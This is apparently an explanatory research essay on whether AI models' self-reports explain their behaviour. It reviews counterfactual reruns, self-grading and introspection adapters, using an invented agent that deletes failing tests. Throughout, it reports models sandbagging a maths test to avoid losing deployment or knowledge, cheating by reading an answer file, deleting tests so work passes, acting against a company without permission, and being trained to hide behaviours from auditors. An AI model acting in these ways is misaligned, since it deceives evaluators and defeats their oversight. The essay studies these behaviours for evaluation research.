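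The researchers tested both possibilities by adding different information to the transcript:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the banner, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. More evidence that the company was real had no detectable effect, but evidence about permission had a large one. Here the model's own account agrees with the counterfactual test.

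But the banner and the note also forbade access. A model that had wrongly assumed permission would stop when it met a prohibition, but so might one that had never thought about permission. In reruns of key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time, so it may have had no view about permission until someone asked. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could have removed its grounds for assuming permission without forbidding anything, for example by giving the real company a name unlike the fictional one.

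Opus 4.7's answers also changed when the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system. The model then conceded every time that the permission did not. This later answer is more accurate about what the model was allowed to do, but the earlier one is probably better evidence of what it had been assuming, if it had been assuming anything.

### A model as judge of its own transcripts

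Aditya and Gerson, who studied the whistleblowing email, also investigated why models sometimes fail a maths test on purpose. In their version, the model finds a document stating that if it scores above 50%, its developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. A model that then gives wrong answers may be trying to avoid those consequences, or it may have misunderstood the document as a request to do badly.

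Aditya and Gerson found signs of this confusion in DeepSeek R1's chain of thought, so they designed two edits to remove it. The first deleted a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, marked the consequences as a comment for developers, and made the document longer. The second moved the consequences into a list of past changes, with a remark that the model wasn't meant to see them. The consequences still applied in both versions, but R1 almost entirely stopped failing on purpose. The same edits worked on OpenAI's o3, and Aditya and Gerson concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the behaviour in both models.

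A researcher who worked on an earlier study of o3, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, disagreed. Part of his evidence was that o3 had graded its own transcripts and concluded that nobody would believe it had merely been confused. On its face, this is an admission by o3.

One of the investigators replied that o3 might not think the same things when judging a transcript as it did when taking the test. The investigator imagined giving o3 a transcript from an entirely different model and telling it that the transcript was its own. o3 might well find strategic deception there too, but that would not be evidence of how o3 itself behaves. This thought experiment would also make a good control. If o3 found deception in the other model's transcripts as often as in its own, its verdict would reflect how it reads such transcripts in general. If it found deception only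 in its own, it might be using information about itself, or its transcripts might look worse. A second reader could help decide between those two possibilities.

Aditya and Gerson found a gap between the two roles in another task, where Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by opening a file that contained the answer. When they asked the model about this at the end of the run, it called the act legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when they presented the run from the outside. Since the verdict changed with the role, neither verdict can simply be taken as what the model thought while cheating.

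The critic said his main results came from tests that changed the consequences and didn't depend on the self-grading. In these tests, o3 failed on purpose when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the document attached control consequences to a high score. Aditya and Gerson objected that the prompt's sentence about deployment could have caused confusion in exactly those cases. The critic then posted results from prompts without that sentence. In many of them, o3 still failed on purpose to avoid losing knowledge or deployment, and the control consequences had no significant effect.

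Aditya and Gerson accepted that this met their objection, and had already withdrawn their strong wording about o3. They still doubted that their version of the task gave strong evidence of a wish to be deployed. Their changes nearly eliminated the behaviour, but confusion may not have been its only cause. The behaviour could have required both a reason for o3 to avoid the consequences and some uncertainty about what the user wanted.

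The critic also argued that some combination of edits could probably make almost any misbehaviour disappear. This is a serious worry if investigators keep trying edits until one works. It is less serious here because Aditya and Gerson developed their edits on R1 and then applied them to o3 unchanged.

### Where an edit can mislead

An edit often changes more than the evaluator intends. Her note about the pricing rules tells the agent that the test is current, but also that somebody maintains it. If deletions had fallen, she couldn't have been sure which of these mattered. Aditya and Gerson had this problem when they presented Kimi's number-guessing task as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%, but the new description also led the model to look for a hidden trick, as if the task were a puzzle. The true effect of removing the evaluation may therefore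 have been larger. A judge model flagged roughly one edit in ten for changing several things, even among the CHIVE experiments that had passed two earlier quality checks.

An edit can fail to change what it was meant to change. Aditya and Gerson also tried adding only a sentence saying that they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still failed on purpose in 50 of 143 runs, or about 35%, compared with 6.3% under their more thorough edits. Its chain of thought shows that it read the sentence but reasoned that the warning about consequences mattered more. Anyone who saw only this count might have concluded that confusion wasn't the cause.

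Sometimes either of two causes is enough to produce a behaviour, so removing only one makes little difference. In the whistleblowing study, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced whistleblowing only from 65% to 59%. Once the researchers had removed several stronger reasons to blow the whistle, the same change reduced it from 19% to 3%. The evaluator should therefore add a fourth version of her task, without the scoring sentence and with the note. If the agent never deletes the test in that version, its view of the test might explain the three deletions that remained when she removed only the scoring sentence. With numbers that small, she would need many more runs to be confident.

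Models may also notice that they are in an experiment. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and found that models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had described their surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. They were right, so it is hard to know what this result means for a real system. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't may not show whether suspicion affects its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle about equally often in both. Suspicion may have had no effect, or, as one reader pointed out, the model might always suspect a test and only sometimes say so.

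For some beliefs, there may be no clean edit, but researchers can instead write the belief directly into the model's reasoning. Anthropic did this with an unreleased research model that had broken into another organisation's system and then stopped when it recognised a real company. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten turns in 5.5% of cases. It always backed off when they added a statement to its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they added one that everything was simulated. With a neutral statement, it backed off in 14% of cases, so inserting text may itself have had some effect.

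This shows that the model's behaviour can depend on the claims about reality in its reasoning, but not that the model held either belief before the researchers wrote it in. The 5.5% also shows that a single run can be misleading. Recognising a real company may well be why the model stopped the first time, but on most other occasions the same discovery wouldn't have stopped it.

Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than such reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting what models write and reruns are sensitive to small choices in the set-up. That sensitivity is a fair reason for caution about reruns, but researchers' experience with self-reports doesn't make the reports accurate. Anthropic's July explanation relied on what the models wrote, and the company changed its mind partly because of the reruns.

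### An order for the work

The evaluator can combine these methods, but the order matters because an earlier step can spoil a later one. For example, if she mentions explanation A before asking an open question, she can no longer learn whether the agent would have come up with it on its own.

1. She saves the full transcript, the files and the exact version of the model. Before she asks anything, she writes down A, B and any other explanation she can think of, along with what each predicts if the situation changes.

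2. She restores the transcript several times and asks in each copy, "What led to the deletion of this test?" She notes explanations that aren't on her list and details she can check. If the agent mentions the limit of forty commands, she confirms it from the log and adds it to the list.

3. She gives the same material to a second reader, preferably a capable model from another developer, and asks the same question. If the second reader also mentions the limit, the agent's answer is still a useful lead but shows no special knowledge. She can also show the transcript to a fresh copy of the agent's own model as another agent's work, to find out whether its verdict depends on whose act it thinks it is judging.

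4. In further copies, she asks the agent about A, B and several foils in the same words, to learn how much its yes is worth.

5. She asks the agent and the second reader to predict the result of each planned edit. "Would you still have deleted the test if nobody had mentioned scoring?" is a question she can soon answer by experiment, and the second reader's predictions show whether the agent has any advantage.

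6. She runs the original task and the edited versions, including one with an irrelevant change and one that combines the edits. The irrelevant change shows how much the rate moves when nothing important is different. She reads some of the new transcripts to check that the agent noticed each edit and took it as she intended.

7. She compares the results with the predictions from the first step. If none of her explanations fits, she looks for a new one in the transcripts and tests it on new runs, because an explanation made to fit the old runs will naturally agree with them.

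In the invented case, the agent might have named the command limit in the second step. The evaluator would then add a version with eighty commands and keep the scoring sentence. If deletions fell from 18 in 30 to 4 in 30, the agent would usually be working on the program when it had enough commands left, and she would have to revise A to say that it deletes the test when it is being scored and has almost run out of commands. The agent's account would have led her to a cause that neither A nor B included, and the new runs would be her reason for believing it.

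## Self-reports from models whose behaviour was implanted by training

Experiments can show the evaluator that one explanation of the deleted test is much more likely than another, but she never has a known correct answer to compare with the agent's account. Researchers can create cases where the answer is known by deliberately training a behaviour into a model. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples.

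Suppose researchers fine-tune a copy of the coding agent on thousands of examples in which it deletes a failing test if the comment above it is more than a year old, and otherwise leaves the test alone. If the copy mentions old comments when asked about its habits, the researchers know it is right because they trained it to behave that way. They can score many such answers and train the model on correct ones so that it reports more accurately.

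This works only if the examples never describe the behaviour in words. Otherwise, the copy could just repeat the description. The researchers also have to check that the copy learned the behaviour, because if it didn't, a denial would be correct.

### Preferences drawn at random

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that no one could predict from common sense. Atkinson and colleagues later adapted this design to look for a shared cause inside a model.

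Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters who each repeatedly chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

score = weight₁ × value₁ + … + weight₅ × value₅

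The models trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights. They were as likely to learn that Macbeth wanted low ceilings as high ones. The training worked, since the weights that best explained the models' later choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. These conversations didn't include the models' earlier choices, so the models couldn't work out the weights by rereading them. The table shows how well the stated weights correlated with the weights the models used.

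| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the implanted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' scores confirm that guessing didn't help. With a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones, so the first reports were informative but rough. The further training used accurate reports for half the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half, so the models had to report weights that this training had not covered.

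This training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had implanted. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because these preferences weren't random. A model could correctly predict its own choices by assuming that most people want a cheaper cereal, and an outsider could make the same guess.

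Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences, as a side effect. The choices and the reports would then both come from training, but a report wouldn't reflect what happened during any particular choice.

### One adapter for many models

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that researchers add to a model and train while leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter that makes many models describe what they have learned.

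The researchers fine-tuned nearly 700 copies of a model, most with one known behaviour each, such as playing down fire risks or adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then attached the same adapter to many of these copies, asked general questions about unusual habits, and trained only the adapter until the copies described their own behaviour. Finally, they trained the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over false ones.

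The adapter and the questions are the same for every copy, so any difference between the answers, such as fire risks in one and spelling in another, has to come from the copies themselves. In a smaller model, adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer raised the rate of correct reports to about 2.4 times its usual level. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already contain the information and that only a small intervention is needed to elicit it.

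They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have worrying behaviours and trained further not to confess to them. An AI investigator questions each model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. This scoring is generous, because someone who doesn't know the answer would still have to work out which of the ten guesses is right.

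Another test bears more directly on motives. Researchers had trained a model in 52 habits that all served one hidden aim, to get high marks from a reward model, a model that grades answers during training. Across 100 questions, the trained model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never mentioned the aim. The adapter had learned from models with a single behaviour to report, so it may not have learned to identify a common purpose. A coding agent with such an adapter might likewise report that it deletes tests it can't pass, but not whether it does so for the score, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

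The adapter also produces many false reports. On a model with no implanted behaviour, it tends to describe behaviours from its own training examples. Shenoy and colleagues used it to look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33% of answers from two models that sandbagged and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so one such report would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 0.5 to about 0.68.

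An ordinary coding agent is a further difficulty because its habits predate any adapter trained for it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours, one of which was writing the expected test results into a program when the task was impossible. The models reported the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers added them after training the adapter, but in 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already present when they trained it. Without the adapter, direct questions never produced a correct report.

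### An adapter for each model

A shared adapter can work on one behaviour and fail on a very similar one. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested Shenoy and colleagues' method on a model that inserts French phrases when the prompt contains some French. For each of 100 questions, the model reported this behaviour correctly at least once in five attempts. A model that answers entirely in French after a secret code word never reported its behaviour correctly, and nearly all its answers confidently described some other behaviour.

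One proposed method trains a separate adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. Researchers first measure how the model's activations differ between this data and ordinary requests. They then ask the model general questions, such as whether anything about its replies is unusual, and train the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answers. The training also discourages the model from performing the behaviour, such as answering in French, instead of describing it.

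Across eight models, including one with no hidden behaviour, 66% of questions received at least one correct report in five attempts, compared with 39% for the shared adapter. The share of answers that described a false behaviour fell from 59% to 29%. When independent raters checked the scoring, the improvement was smaller, and false reports fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested the model with the code word at five stages of its fine-tuning. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report while the code word had little effect, but more than half did once the model had largely learned to switch to French. The reports seem to have depended on what the model had learned. The adapter wasn't simply summarising the fine-tuning data, because that data was the same throughout.

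The method is biased towards reporting something, though, because the adapter trains on answers that start with supplied words such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which imply that there is something to report. This may encourage false reports, as a leading question does. An evaluator also couldn't easily use the method on a commercial coding agent, since she would need the training data that produced the habit, and the developer may not know which data that was.

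### Explaining behaviour that nobody implanted

When nobody implanted the behaviour, the answer key has to come from experiments. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a model:

- What sort of text activates a particular internal feature?
- How does the output change if researchers replace part of the model's activations with those from another sentence, such as one about Rome instead of Paris?
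- How does the answer to a multiple-choice question change if researchers remove a hint such as "Hint: B"?

For the last two, they trained two models on questions about themselves and about each other. The table shows how often the predictions were exactly right.

| Model explained | Change | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Activations replaced | 64.0% | 54.1% |
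| Llama-3.1-8B | Activations replaced | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint removed | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Hint removed | 18.2% | 33.1% |

In the experiment with activations, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. In the experiment with hints, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself, by about 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this to Llama being weak at the task in general. They still see evidence of privileged access, because each model did better at explaining itself than at explaining the other. But an evaluator deciding which model to ask about a behaviour needs to compare the two models' explanations of that same behaviour, and Qwen's explanations of Llama were better.

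In the experiment with internal features, Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen did, but the closely related Llama-3-8B described them about as well. A much larger Llama model improved considerably after the researchers matched its activations to the smaller model's. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from having similar internals, which fits Song and colleagues' objection. This may not matter to an evaluator in practice, since the agent's own model is usually the easiest similar model to find.

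Results with hints may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* cites a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. CHIVE's researchers therefore trained two Qwen models on the results of its experiments, which mostly concern ordinary conversations. Each model read its own transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then said whether the edit would change its behaviour.

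After this training, both models were substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, though neither had trained on hints. They also improved on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source. Their final accuracy was close to that of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts, so they may have learned only what a strong outside reader could already work out.

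The researchers also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The blog version of *Would this change your answer?* describes these results as weaker and mixed. With hints, only the larger model improved noticeably, from 0.59 to 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, weaker predictors did better and stronger ones did worse.

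The training data may partly explain this, because the models learned from CHIVE's written explanations, which are less reliable than its measurements. Open-ended questions are also harder because the model has to find the cause itself. For the deleted test, this kind of training would help most with "Would you have left the test alone without the comment?", which the evaluator can already answer by experiment. She needs more help with "What led to the deletion?", the kind of question where the training helped least.

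### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves. An answer key prepared before that training may then describe behaviour the model no longer has.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained model describes its old or new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its response would change without a certain part of the prompt, using a fixed answer key from the original model. Training also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour. Its behaviour still changed somewhat, so the key no longer matched it on some questions.

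On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model usually gave the one that fitted its new behaviour. It did so in 79% of cases involving hints, 82% involving moral judgements about people's stories and 63% involving refusals of requests. A model that had only memorised the key should have favoured the explanation that fitted the old behaviour.

The model's explanations also matched behaviour it had learned from other training. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without any explanations. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time, while a model without that extra training could only guess. In the model trained on hints, changes to activations that affected its answers tended to affect its explanations in the same direction (correlation 0.89).

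The result depends on the training method. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues suspect that the key has to agree with the model's current behaviour most of the time. When they added random errors to the key, the effect appeared at 70% agreement but not at 60%. Yet it also appeared when the whole key came from a Llama model whose explanations matched Qwen's only 53% of the time. Tests with different learning rates also gave evidence against their theory. They trained and tested each model on one narrow task, so it is unclear whether broader training would have the same effect.

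### From a tendency to a single act

The studies of implanted behaviour mostly trained models to report general tendencies, but the evaluator wants an account of one deletion. An agent with a good adapter might correctly say, "I delete tests when the comment above them is old," but the scoring sentence could still have caused this deletion. The agent's report gives her a reason to take the comment more seriously as a possible cause, though she could get similar information by counting what happens in other runs.

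The best reply is that Li and colleagues, Guo and colleagues and the CHIVE researchers ask models about particular prompts and responses. A model that correctly says it would have answered differently without a hint has identified what triggered one answer, which is much closer to the case of the deleted test than a report about habits is. But that answer was often only a single letter, whereas the deletion came after many steps and many random draws. In CHIVE, the correct answer describes how an edit changes the rate of a behaviour over 30 responses, so even there the model reports what it tends to do in one situation.

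None of these studies shows that training a model to report its tendencies makes it better at explaining single acts. Researchers could test this by implanting two triggers for deleting tests in the same agent, such as an old comment and a mention of scoring. They would train the agent to report its tendencies, then ask it about individual runs with both triggers present. The transcript wouldn't show which trigger mattered, but they could find out by restarting each run many times without one or the other. If the agent identified the important trigger more often than a second reader who knew about both tendencies, the training would also have helped it explain single acts.

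### Whether the reporter is the model that acted

If the evaluator trains an adapter for the agent after the deletion, the agent with the adapter, like a newer version of the agent, is no longer quite the model that deleted the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They trained only the explainer and kept the model under study fixed, so their explainers weren't strictly explaining themselves.

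Guo and colleagues' results provide a good answer if the developer trains the agent to explain itself before release. The same model then deletes the test and explains the deletion, and its explanations may still match its behaviour after further training.

But the results suggest a risk for an evaluator who trains a reporter afterwards. If the reporter's explanations follow its own current behaviour, they will be wrong about the original agent wherever the two behave differently. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the trained models matched the original's behaviour on only about 80% of questions, despite the penalty. The evaluator can check for such differences by running the agent with its adapter on the original task and on the edited versions. If it still deletes the test in about 18 of 30 runs, and in far fewer without the scoring sentence, its account is more likely to apply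 to the original agent.

She can also leave the adapter off until the agent has finished. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe an existing method, Split Personality Training, in which a model responds normally and an adapter then switches on to review the response. In one test on a model with a hidden aim, the method detected the problem 96% of the time. If the software also saved the activations from the original run, the adapter could use them to review the deletion.

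### Whose categories the reporter learns

People choose the behaviours and write the descriptions that a reporter trains on, and these choices can greatly affect its accuracy. When Shenoy and colleagues included models trained to play harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, although the AuditBench models were the same in both cases. They suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter against reporting harmful behaviour.

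Training a reporter on many examples labelled "reward hacking" could cause the opposite problem. The agent might then give reward hacking as its reason for deleting the test, whatever the actual cause, much as a psychoanalytic patient can learn to describe her childhood in her analyst's terms.

Answer keys based on experiments avoid much of this. Researchers can measure whether removing a comment changes the number of deletions without labelling the deletions. They still choose which changes to test, so the key can leave out causes they haven't thought of. Adapters can also generalise beyond their training examples. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter sometimes described sandbagging in general, although its training examples only covered sandbagging on particular topics.

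To measure how much of a report comes from the examples, the evaluator could fine-tune a copy of the agent to leave failing tests in place, check that it does so, then attach the adapter and ask the same questions. If the copy is as likely as the agent to admit to deleting tests, the agent's admission is almost no evidence about the agent.
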